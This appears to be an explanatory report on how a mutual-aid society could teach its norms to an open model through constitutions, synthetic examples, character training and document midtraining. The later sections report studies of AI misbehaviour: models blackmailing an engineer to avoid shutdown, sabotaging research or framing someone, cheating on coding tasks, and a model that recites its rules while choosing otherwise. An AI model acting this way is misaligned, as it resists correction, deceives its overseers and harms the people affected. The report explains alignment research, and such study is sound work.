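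*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) compares the criticism step across several small models that the researchers had first made less likely to refuse harmful requests. It reports the largest reductions in harm for two models based on Llama, especially a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason before answering. Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 improved little because they often failed to identify their first answers as harmful. The ordinary Llama usually identified the harm but tended to add a warning and leave the harmful content in place. Yet all the models did fairly well on a test of recognising unsafe content, so a good score on such a test doesn't guarantee that a model can criticise its own answers.

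These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones of the same size may do better. A group can also have a larger open-weight model do the judging and train the small model on the results, rather than making the small model supervise itself. Open Character Training, a later method for open models, has a larger model write the preferred answers.

### The Swiss charter

Switzerland has the most complete example of a national constitution for an open model. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed Apertus and published its weights, code and training data. EPFL announced the latest version in *Apertus 1.5*. The technical report on the first version, *Apertus* (2025), describes a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, a little over two pages long. The charter draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for several languages.

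The developers wrote the charter themselves, then asked 163 Swiss residents how far a chatbot should follow each article. About 88% of the participants passed an attention check. On average, 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed with an article. Counting the undecided, about 91% of responses were favourable. The least popular article, on leaving licensed advice to professionals, had 92.6% support among those with an opinion.

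These figures are so high mostly because the articles are general. Hardly anyone in any country would object to clear answers, verified facts or preventing harm. Respondents could accept or reject articles but not add any, so the survey was a much weaker form of participation than the American vote. The developers plan to open the charter to wider contributions.

For controversial questions, the developers had Qwen3, an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, read the whole charter, rate candidate answers from 1 to 9, and then compare the five best in pairs. Apertus learned from how each answer ranked among ten that it had written itself. By May 2026 the developers were using several open-weight models as judges, according to Schlag (2026), who describes Apertus as trained without *direct* human feedback. The word "direct" matters because, for uncontroversial questions, the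 first version relied on a ready-made reward model that had learned from 26 million preference pairs, which people and AI had selected together. The Swiss project did not have to collect labels because it could use the results of other people's labelling.

The developers also tested their judge, Qwen3, by having it make a good answer worse step by step and then checking whether its scores followed the same order. This is a sensible test of whether the judge can tell good answers from bad ones. But it can't show whether a model from a Chinese company understands neutrality as the Swiss do, because Qwen3 produced all of the answers and all of the scores. Using several judges would reduce the effect of any one judge's quirks, but it wouldn't correct a misreading that they all share.

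The society could run the missing test with a small set of human labels. It could write 200 pairs of answers that differ on its own norms, have a panel of members choose the better answer in each pair, and compare the panel's choices with the judge's. If they agree on 160 pairs, the true rate of agreement is probably between 74% and 86%. The 40 disagreements would be the most useful result. If the judge keeps choosing answers that refer indebted members to a bank, the principle about the fund needs clearer wording or an example. If it chooses correctly on the payday loan but prefers answers that send frightened wives to a mediator, the society should fix that before it lets the judge label anything.

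## Can a larger model write the training data?

A constitution could save the mutual-aid society from labelling thousands of pairs, but someone still has to write the prompts and answers. InstructGPT and PALMS paid people to write example answers. Since 2022, many projects have had a model write both the prompts and the answers. People contribute only a small sample of the data they want, or a statement of their values, and the model turns it into thousands of examples.

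### From 175 tasks to 52,000

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with an example answer. They repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and had it write more. GPT-3 also wrote the answers. A program discarded instructions worded too similarly to existing ones and obvious failures, such as answers that repeated the question. This left 52,445 instructions, about 300 for each human-written one.

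GPT-3's score on a test of unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9 after it was fine-tuned on its own output. An early InstructGPT scored 40.8. One of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples and found that 92% of the instructions made sense but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. Wang and colleagues think the bad examples still helped because most had the right format or were partly correct. A group teaching norms can't accept as many bad answers, because the model would learn the wrong norm from a well-formatted answer that sends an indebted member to a bank.

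*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples from the same 175 tasks, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five of the researchers compared answers from Alpaca and the OpenAI model without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. But Alpaca made up facts more often than the OpenAI model, and wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The values of the model that writes the data can also enter the data, and its terms of use may restrict what a group does with the result.

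A group can run its own generator, though this may be slow. *REFINE-AF* (2025) used the same 175 tasks with open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and took about 20 days to generate 15,000 instructions.

Later projects mostly work the same way. People supply a seed, a model generates examples from it, a model or a program filters or rewrites them, and the developers train on what remains. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) changed the generation step by asking for prompts topic by topic, to make the red-team prompts more varied. For a community, the choice of seed matters more than the generation step, because its values enter the data through the seed.

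### Turning a national survey into preference pairs

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used the Integrated Values Survey as a seed. The survey combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and contains answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers sorted related questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people ought to act or what they should aim for. They dropped questions such as whether elections are fair or how often someone attends religious services, because the answers don't help an assistant decide what to recommend. Two of the researchers labelled the groups separately and agreed on about 80% of them.

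They then picked 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's population by sex, age and education. In their simulations, 100 people were enough for this match, though a sample of that size measures opinion only to within about ten percentage points.

The researchers generated the training data in two stages. In the first, a model received one respondent's demographic details, a group of survey questions and the person's answers. It wrote five situations in which such a person might ask for advice, each with a short answer that fitted the respondent's values and another that argued for a contrasting position. The researchers instructed the model to take sides. In the second stage, a model expanded each short answer into a full reply that kept to its position. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The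 preferred reply advises against it and suggests reporting the dangers through official channels. The work was assigned at random to three models from OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, so that no single model's tendencies would dominate.

These pairs avoid the weakness that Bhatia and colleagues found in standard preference data, where both answers usually take the same position. The survey response determines which answer counts as preferred, so nobody has to choose. But the model has to infer how a general attitude applies to a particular case. A respondent who told an interviewer that family is very important never said whether he would turn down a promotion for it. Agarwal and colleagues read 50 examples and found 49 of them faithful to the survey answers, though with so small a sample the true error rate could be as high as 10%. They also noticed some odd details, including a cannabis shop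 in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

The researchers say the dataset has about 500,000 preference examples. But 2,000 respondents with five examples in each of 41 question groups would give 410,000 examples, which fits the sizes of their training sets better.

### Did the survey data work?

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of middle managers that scores societies on nine cultural dimensions. One dilemma is whether to award bonuses equally or by merit. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers measured how far each copy's average on each dimension was from its country's GLOBE score.

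Training reduced this error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%. Giving the model the country's actual GLOBE scores did not reliably reduce the error, even though those scores were the correct answers on the test.

The researchers also made a dataset for India from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented characters. They used the same two stages and models, so the main difference was whether the examples started from an invented character or a real survey response.

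| Training data for India | Preference pairs | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | 0 | 1.304 | |
| Invented characters | 5,000 | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| Survey answers | 5,000 | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| Survey answers, full set | 18,096 | 0.943 | −27.7% |

The survey answers more than doubled the improvement, which is good evidence that surveying people is worth the effort even when a model writes all the text. The first 5,000 pairs produced about two-thirds of the gain from the full set. The best Indian model was still wrong by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

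PLURAL's survey-based data also beat Community Alignment, which contains people's actual choices. For India, Community Alignment had three times as many training pairs but led to only a moderate improvement, and for Brazil it led to none. The test probably suits PLURAL better, because both pose explicit dilemmas about values, whereas many of Community Alignment's choices depend on what makes a helpful everyday answer. The researchers tried to reduce this advantage by using only conversations that annotators had started themselves, on topics that mattered to them.

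In a further test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan each read ten pairs of answers and picked the answer in each pair that was more typical of their country's values. Of these people, 104 compared the survey-trained models with the original Llama, and they chose the survey-trained model with a probability of 66%. The figure was above 70% in India and Japan but only 58% in Brazil, where the result could be due to chance. The other 72 compared the survey-trained models with models trained on Community Alignment. They preferred the survey-trained models 57% overall, which was not statistically significant, although the 62% preference in India was.

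These percentages are higher than we should expect in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most. Most of the Indian and Brazilian evaluators were men under 30. The evaluators also said which answer fitted their own values, but the researchers left those replies out of the paper because the sample was too small to represent a country. People found the answers typical of their country, but we don't know whether they would want such advice, so the society should ask its members whether they would.

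The trained models were also too similar. On the GLOBE dimensions, the five models differed only about 18% as much as the five countries do. The training data did contain the differences, since a simple classifier could identify a respondent's country from it 78% of the time, against 20% for guessing. DPO seems to have lost most of them. Training the models to imitate the preferred answers instead preserved 30% of the differences after two passes through the data. This is another reason for a small group with distinctive norms to start with example answers.

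PLURAL reproduces whatever the respondents said. If someone told the interviewer that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains arguments for that view. Scores for gender equality barely changed during training, and the researchers suspect that safety norms already present in the models prevented a larger change.

The survey has no questions about the society's interest-free fund, so the society can't use the survey itself, but it could copy the method. If 100 randomly chosen members each answered 40 groups of questions, the same process would produce 20,000 preference pairs.

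### Training a character from ten sentences

A group that has already agreed on its principles can use those as the seed. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published an open version of a method that AI companies use to shape an assistant's personality. They wrote 11 constitutions, each with about ten statements in the first person, for characters that included a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and a deliberately harmful one. For each character they then did the following:

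1. They wrote five prompts by hand for every statement, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters expanded each set to 50. This gave about 500 prompts, to which they added those from LIMA.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered every prompt with the constitution in its instructions. The small model in training answered the same prompts without it.
3. They trained the small model with DPO, treating the larger model's answers as preferred and the small model's own as rejected.
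4. The small model then wrote 10,000 texts about itself, such as diary entries and letters, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tuned it on these 12,000 texts.

The training examples leave out the instructions that contained the constitution, so the model learns to behave as if it had read them.

Maiya and colleagues applied the method to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. To test whether the character would last, they told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Models given a character only through a prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant, while the trained models usually stayed in character. Step 4 helped with this. In a related test, the small model continued a conversation that its untrained version had begun. Adding the self-written texts raised a classifier's score for recognising the right character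 from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, where 1 is perfect. A model judge also found the trained version more coherent than the prompted one in 89% of comparisons for Llama, but in only 57% for Gemma.

The researchers report that ordinary abilities hardly suffered, except in the harmful character. But in their results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, also fell from 54.7% to about 47.5% for the two well-meaning characters they tested, so the society should include factual questions in its own tests.

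GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the preferred answers and judged the results. The researchers acknowledge that no human rated any of them. Most of the characters also concern how the assistant speaks. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined to help and differed mainly in tone. Training a model to send debtors to the fund before a bank would change the advice itself.

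Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested a disposition that does change decisions. They tried to make models cautious with money to a precise degree, accepting good bets and refusing reckless ones. The teacher was a copy of the same model with the constitution in its prompt, so no larger model took part. Two Gemma models, with 12 and 31 billion parameters, learned to behave almost like their prompted copies, while two Qwen models improved much less. Statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better than procedures ("Whenever a decision touches...") in all four models, and adding worked examples to the constitution usually didn't help.

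However, the larger Gemma was too cautious on every test item near the line between a good bet and a bad one. It had learned the general attitude but not when caution becomes excessive. The society's assistant could learn the rule about mediators without learning when danger overrides it. All four models also developed an unintended stronger preference for immediate rewards.

### Why Anthropic rewrites the answers

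Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence about what makes generated examples effective. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies, placed in fictional situations, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced such behaviour in its own models. The paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in 22% of trials.

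The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 generated conversations that resembled the tests, with the assistant always behaving well. This reduced the rate of bad behavior only to 15%. They then generated new conversations by giving Claude an extra instruction to think carefully about its role and about society's rules, and removed the instruction before training. In the new conversations, the assistant behaved as well as before but also gave ethical reasons for its actions. Training on these conversations reduced the rate to about 3%, and enlarging the dataset to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

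A very different dataset of only 3 million tokens worked equally well. In each conversation, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In the published example, a user who runs cybersecurity for a power grid asks how far automated defences should act without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and some alternatives, and leaves the exact limit to the people responsible for the grid. If that example is of typical length, the dataset contains only two or three thousand conversations.

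To write these conversations, Claude divided the constitution into sections, invented situations for each one and wrote the user's message. It then revised the message to sound more like a real person, since people seldom introduce themselves by name or lay out every detail neatly. Next it drafted an answer, reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit.

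Without the last step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%, hardly better than with no training. Leaving out the revision of the user's message raised the rate only to 2%, which could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 did the rewriting for its own training data, so the benefit came from comparing each answer with the text and did not require a larger model. Newer models may be able to draft and rewrite in a single step.

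In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on articles about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Training on such documents raises other questions, including whether the effect survives later training.

These studies all tested a laboratory's own model for misconduct, which is very different from testing whether a model follows a community's norms. Claude already knew from pretraining that blackmail is wrong, but it wouldn't know the society's lending rules. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that other organisations, with different models and training systems, may get different results.

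de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried the lesson about reasons on an open-weight Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They wanted it to take animal suffering seriously when giving advice. One set of examples explained the advice by the animals' welfare, while another kept the same practical recommendations but gave ordinary reasons such as convenience. The model trained on the first set showed more concern for animals on 200 new prompts, and it still answered coding questions normally. Part of the gain may be superficial, because a model that has practised talking about suffering will naturally impress a judge that scores expressed concern.

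Explanations that GPT-4.1 rewrote had a stronger effect than those the small model rewrote itself, but they also caused a larger drop in the small model's score on difficult science questions. In another experiment, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, the researchers recovered most of a similar loss by mixing in ordinary answers that the model had written before training. The society can do this with little extra work because nobody has to check these answers against its norms.

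### Forty principles for the society

Suppose the society's members have agreed on 40 principles and written five realistic prompts for each. They also pick 30 pairs of principles that can conflict, such as trying a mediator first and keeping people safe, and write five prompts for each pair. That makes 70 sets of five prompts, or 350 in all. A larger open-weight model expands each set to 50 prompts, for a total of 3,500.

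The larger model then drafts an answer to each prompt. Its instructions include the constitution and a sheet of facts about the society, such as the volunteers' phone number. In a second pass, it compares each answer with the relevant principles and rewrites it, giving the reasons for the advice. This produces 3,500 example answers. If the society also saves the small model's answers from before training as rejected ones, it has 3,500 preference pairs too. Alpaca's data cost about one cent per example, and even at ten times that price the society would pay around $340.

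Members need to check the work at several points. The times below are rough guesses.

| Stage | What members do | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the seed | Write 350 prompts, at three minutes each | 17.5 |
| After the prompts are expanded | Read ten from each set, at 15 seconds each | 3 |
| After the answers are rewritten | Two members read five answers from each of 65 sets, and all 50 from each of the five sets about danger, at three minutes each | 57.5 |
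| After training | Write 100 new questions, and have three members judge each answer | 15 |

Members reading the expanded prompts should look for situations that would never arise in the society and for prompts where the principle doesn't apply. A few prompts where it doesn't apply are useful if the answers correctly ignore the principle. One likely mistake in the answers is a mourning custom borrowed from a better-documented religion. If the two readers disagree about an answer, the principle may be unclear, and the society should settle its wording before generating that set again.

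Reading five answers out of 50 is enough to catch a principle that the larger model has generally misunderstood. If half of the answers in a set are wrong, the sample will include at least one of them 97% of the time. If only one answer in ten is wrong, the sample will miss the problem more often than not. Members read every answer in the five sets about danger, which include the woman whose husband hits her, because that risk is too high.

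The checks and the seed take 93 hours, compared with 3,500 hours to write all 3,500 answers by hand at an hour each. In 93 hours, members could instead write about as many answers as PALMS used. Nobody has tested whether thousands of generated answers teach a community's norms better than 80 or 90 careful ones by its own members. The society could find out by training one model on each set and having members judge both models on the same 100 questions. Either way, it would first have to agree on the 40 principles, which could easily take an organisation with 20,000 members longer than everything in the table.

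## Can documents about values replace examples, and does the effect last?

Each of the society's 3,500 example answers would show its assistant behaving well in one situation, but members will also ask about situations no example covers. Document training is meant to prepare a model for those. A larger model writes thousands of articles, reports or stories in which an assistant acts on a group's values, and the group trains its own model to predict this text, as in pretraining. Researchers call the method midtraining when it comes between pretraining and instruction training, and synthetic document fine-tuning otherwise. Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AI systems were documents of this kind.

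### Why a document might teach more than an answer

A model trained on an example answer usually learns to predict only the words of the answer. It may learn to mention the interest-free fund when someone brings up a payday loan, and nothing broader. Training on a document uses every word, so the text can also give the rule, the reasons for it and the cases where it doesn't apply. The society might use a newsletter article in which the assistant tells a member about the fund and a loan officer explains why members lend to each other without interest.

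Documents may also change what a model has learned about AI assistants. Pretraining text contains a lot about AI systems, much of it fiction or research about systems that deceive people, and a base model told to act as an assistant may imitate those systems. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (word pieces). For some models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices.

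The researchers then gave the models dilemmas with two options. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers or to the AI's own goals. The standard model chose the bad option 45% of the time. Documents about well-behaved AIs reduced this to 9%, and documents about misbehaving ones raised it to 51%. The researchers had generated about 2,800 good-behaviour documents for each of these dilemmas, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on dilemmas for which they had generated none.

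The effect lasted through full instruction and preference training on about two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the standard model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as using them throughout. Without the instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates of bad choices were 15.2% and 13.2%, respectively. This matters because a community can't afford to pretrain a model but can continue training a base model it has downloaded.

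The test questions are short multiple-choice questions about AI misconduct. The later training data mostly dealt with other risks, so little of it would have counteracted the documents. In the LessWrong discussion of *alignment pretraining*, one reader suspected that much of the effect arose because the documents closely resembled the test questions. Even the questions without matching documents covered the same kinds of situation.

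### A small group teaches its own value

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a small research group, has come closest to what a community would do. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) wanted a model to consider animal welfare when giving advice. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write about 2,500 to 3,000 documents from a template that combined 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, eight document types and seven styles of argument. The documents described competent organisations that considered animal welfare and got better results, and AI assistants that naturally did the same, but never told the reader to care about animals.

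For comparison, the researchers made a similar number of question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant gave compassionate advice. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1, an assistant with 8 billion parameters, on the documents and another on the pairs. They then tested both copies on ANIMA, which has 26 questions. In one, a farmer asks how to schedule spraying against aphids, and a good answer mentions the harm to animals even though the farmer didn't ask about it. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the copy trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40.4%.

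The comparison favours the documents because they gave the model 5.12 million tokens to learn from, 27 times the 0.19 million in the answers. The researchers also developed the questions alongside their training experiments, which may have fitted the test to the method. They asked each question 30 times, which reduces the random variation between answers but can't show how the model would do on a different set of 26 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the test, and nobody has checked its verdicts against those of human experts. The result shows that a few thousand documents can strongly change a model's answers, but not that documents work better than the same amount of text in the form of answers.

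Two further experiments support the idea that documents teach broadly. In the first, a model trained on the animal documents, which never mentioned people, gave more compassionate advice about people than a model trained on documents about urban density. The questions included how to stop a homeless person from asking for money outside an office. The test had only 15 questions, and both models often wrote garbled replies. In the second, documents that tied compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents that only praised animal welfare. The society's documents should therefore describe both what its members believe and what its assistant does.

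The society shouldn't copy the invented evidence in the sample memos. One memo credits a park in Singapore with reducing the displacement of urban foxes by 65%, and others attribute made-up findings to real institutions. A model trained on such text may repeat these claims to members. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *alignment pretraining could backfire* argued that developers don't need to deceive a model and can tell it that the stories are synthetic, and doubted that this would weaken the effect. The society could label its documents as illustrations and include only true facts about the fund.

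### The advantage disappears

Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both copies on ordinary instruction data that had nothing to do with animals.

| When the models took the test | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any other training | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| After 2,500 unrelated examples | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| After 5,000 unrelated examples | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points, not significant |

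The first 2,500 examples removed about five-sixths of the documents' advantage. That is very little training by commercial standards, though there were also few documents. The paper concludes that document training is more robust than instruction training, but this is hard to reconcile with these figures, because the question-and-answer copy's score never fell.

That copy's score rose by 11 points during training that had no animal content. The test therefore partly measures how well a model answers questions in general, and what the model originally learned about animals may account for very little of the 52.2% in the last row.

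Tice and colleagues found a lasting effect, but Brazilek and Tidmarsh did not. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain this, because they trained their model on the documents after its instruction training. However, Tice and colleagues also used at least 500 million document tokens, about a hundred times as many, so the difference in results could come from order, quantity or both.

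### 190 million tokens against 164 examples

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. It used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter with seven rules determines which crew gets each job. For example, a crew must be skilled enough and have made fewer than three voyages that week, and crews with fewer voyages that year get priority. The charter never mentions cost, so a clerk that follows it will often choose a different crew from one that tries to maximize profit.

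The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, mixed with ordinary text. After general instruction training, they gave it 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. They then tested it on cases where the two conflicted. In a variation, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with either examples that favoured profit or examples that favoured the charter. The table shows how often each model followed the charter.

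| Documents about the charter | All examples fit both motives | 164 examples favour the charter | 164 examples favour profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 77% | 5% |
| 190 million tokens | 90% | 92% | 13% |
| 1 billion tokens | 89% | 94% | 17% |

The documents worked very well as long as the examples were neutral. When 164 examples favoured profit, charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and using five times as many documents hardly helped. Even by the paper's largest count, those examples contained only about 180,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth of the 190 million in the documents. In a model trained without documents, 164 examples that favoured the charter raised charter-following from 37% to 77%. A few hundred well-chosen examples look like a much better use of a group's limited time than a huge number of documents.

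The result is less strange than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 8,028 examples fit both motives and gave the model no reason to prefer either. All the examples that distinguished the two motives favoured profit, so a model that always chose for profit would get all 8,192 examples right, while one that followed the charter would get 164 wrong. A mixture in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit also removed most of the documents' benefit.

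Most of the society's 3,500 examples would follow its norms where an ordinary assistant wouldn't, so 70 bad ones would be a small minority of the relevant evidence. The risk is greater for a norm that few examples test. If only a dozen answers involve a husband who controls his wife's money, and most wrongly recommend a mediator, the documents about safety probably won't be enough to make the model follow the rule. That is another reason for members to read every answer in the sets about danger.

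Talking to the model would not have exposed the problem. The model that followed the charter in 13% of cases did about as well on a quiz about its rules as the one that followed it in 90%, and claimed about as often to put rules before profit. It also recited the rules when asked how it would choose a crew. In a related experiment, a model that reasons before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning, then picked the profitable crew. An assistant could likewise explain the society's lending principles correctly and still send a debtor to a bank, so members should test it with realistic requests for help.

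### Rules that no example demonstrates

The main hope for document training is that it will cover situations for which a group has no examples. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the seven rules out of the examples. This time all the examples favoured the charter. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two missing rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without them. The models followed the five rules that the examples covered almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

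Some of that improvement came from examples in the documents. About half of the charter documents worked through a particular assignment, and the rest only described the clerks' principles. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. They also trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma on the neutral examples and on documents with every worked case removed. It followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the usual documents and 22% with no documents. A document that shows the assistant handling a particular request would probably help the society more than an essay on mutual aid.

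Another experiment had worse results. Researchers trained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and there is a third truth value, Perhaps, alongside True and False. They then trained the models on code that used four of the language's unusual rules. The models used those four rules more often after the code training, but they used four other rules, which appeared only in the documents, less often. The models seem to have learned from the code examples that the language has only the rules shown there.

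Documents had no effect on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, even at 50 million tokens. The 12-billion-parameter model needed more than a million tokens before the documents had a clear effect, and it reached its 65% at 50 million. At around 1,500 tokens per document, 50 million tokens is about 33,000 documents, far more than the society's members could read.

Putting the full list of rules in the prompt is simpler and may make the documents unnecessary. Doing so noticeably improved the choices of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, but reminding it that it was a dispatcher, or naming the charter, didn't. The society's 40 principles would fit easily in a prompt too.

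Baines and colleagues trained only one model for most conditions, and they point out that companies may have better methods than the public ones they copied. No model had seen the artificial charter in pretraining, whereas the society's values resemble those of many religious and cooperative traditions, which should make them easier to teach. But norms about grief are less precise than a clerk's rules, which should make them harder to teach.

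### Results from two large developers

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the method of Tice and colleagues on a stronger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about AIs behaving well, and a second on the same amount of text about AIs behaving badly. A third copy got neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

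On the multiple-choice questions that Tice and colleagues used, the copies ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller. On more varied conversations, the good and bad documents mostly gave similar results, and both kinds often led to better behaviour than no documents. When the models acted as agents, for instance on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

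This supports the suspicion that the original effect depended on how closely the test resembled the documents. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may just make the subject of misbehaviour more prominent, which could help later training. It tried only one collection of fictional scenarios, without mixing in ordinary text, and thinks other kinds of documents might do better. A community's documents would also describe everyday advice, which is much closer to how members would use the assistant.

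Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its intended traits and on example conversations. The documents improved behaviour on most of their safety tests, often adding to the gains from the conversations. But getting this to work took many weeks, and along the way the documents frequently damaged the model's other abilities. Documents were better than conversations at teaching the model to list its values, but early versions of the model could list those values before they reliably acted on them.

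The team also ran into the same problem as the over-cautious Gemma, which had learned a trait without its limits. If every document shows the assistant displaying a trait, the model can easily learn to display it all the time. A similar pattern in the team's example conversations taught the model to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The trait description that worked best explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow them. The society's documents, like its prompts, need to include some cases where a principle doesn't apply.

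### Why the earlier behaviour comes back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation for these losses, which they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset $D_1$ and a small value dataset $D_2$, and then receives a little training on something else. Let $\Delta_i$ be how much worse the model now fits dataset $i$. Under their assumptions, up to a constant factor,

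$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2.$$

The damage to a model's fit to a dataset is inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 100,000 times as large as the society's documents, the model's fit to the documents worsens on the order of 100,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining text. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

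Researchers trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. The models trained on the most positive or safe examples started out best but deteriorated fastest, and the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. Performance also fell faster at first in larger models and those with more pretraining. This is discouraging for groups that hope a better model will retain their values more firmly.

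The theory fits the animal-welfare result but doesn't fully explain it. It treats the datasets as one pool, so it can't show whether the order of training matters. The experiments also reversed the original lesson on purpose, while the animal-welfare model lost what it had learned during unrelated training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity by proposing that later examples do much more harm when their answers differ most from what the trained model would have written. If so, a group adding new skills to its assistant could look for such examples and review or drop them first.

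### The order of training, and the next model

It seems better to train a model on documents about values before instruction training, but a community that downloads a finished assistant gets a model that has already had instruction training, and repeating it is expensive. Training the finished assistant on the documents can damage it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that doing this to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised the probability it gave to Harry Potter being a real person from 1% to 55%, even though the documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter. The model's preferences between unrelated things also became much less consistent.

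Their remedy, grafting, requires both the base model and the assistant made from it. The group trains the base model on the documents and records the change in its weights, $\Delta$. It then adds that change to the assistant:

$$\theta_{\text{assistant}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{assistant}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

This might work because the right-hand side is the base model plus what the documents taught it, plus what the developer's later training taught it, as if the documents had come first. With grafting, the chance for Harry Potter was 25%, which is still strange but much better. Grafting can also weaken the effect of the documents. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it changed behaviour only about a third as much as direct training did.

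Nutter and colleagues also tested a 120-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on documents about a constitution. The table gives the share of trials in which the model used blackmail. The first row comes from the model's creators.

| Stage of training | No constitution documents | Documents before the later training | Documents grafted on afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 19% | 0% | Not applicable |
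| After instruction training | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

Instruction training undid most of the documents' effect, even though the documents came early. A graft added after instruction training kept the effect. Nobody trained the grafted model further, so the last column shows that grafting avoids this loss, but not whether a grafted value would survive new training.

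This suggests that the society should graft any documents onto the assistant first, then train it on the society's own example answers, and do no unrelated training after that. If the society later wants to teach the assistant something else, such as bookkeeping, it should mix its value examples into the new data and repeat its tests. No one has tried this whole sequence on a community's norms.

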